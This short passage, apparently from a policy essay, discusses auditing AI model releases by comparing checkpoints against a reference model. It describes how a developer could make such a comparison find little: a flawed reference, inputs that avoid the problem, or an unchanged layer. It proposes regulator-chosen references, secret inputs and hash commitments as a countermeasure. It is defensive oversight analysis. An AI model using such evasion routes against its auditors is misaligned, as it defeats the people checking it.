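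A developer that runs its own comparison can also choose one that finds little. It could use a reference model that already has the problem, texts that don't trigger it, or a layer where little changed. Regulators should choose the reference model and some of the inputs themselves, and keep those inputs secret until the developer has handed over hashes of both checkpoints. The Commission already has the legal power to repeat a comparison with its own experts, and doing so for even a few releases would give developers a reason to report honestly on the rest.
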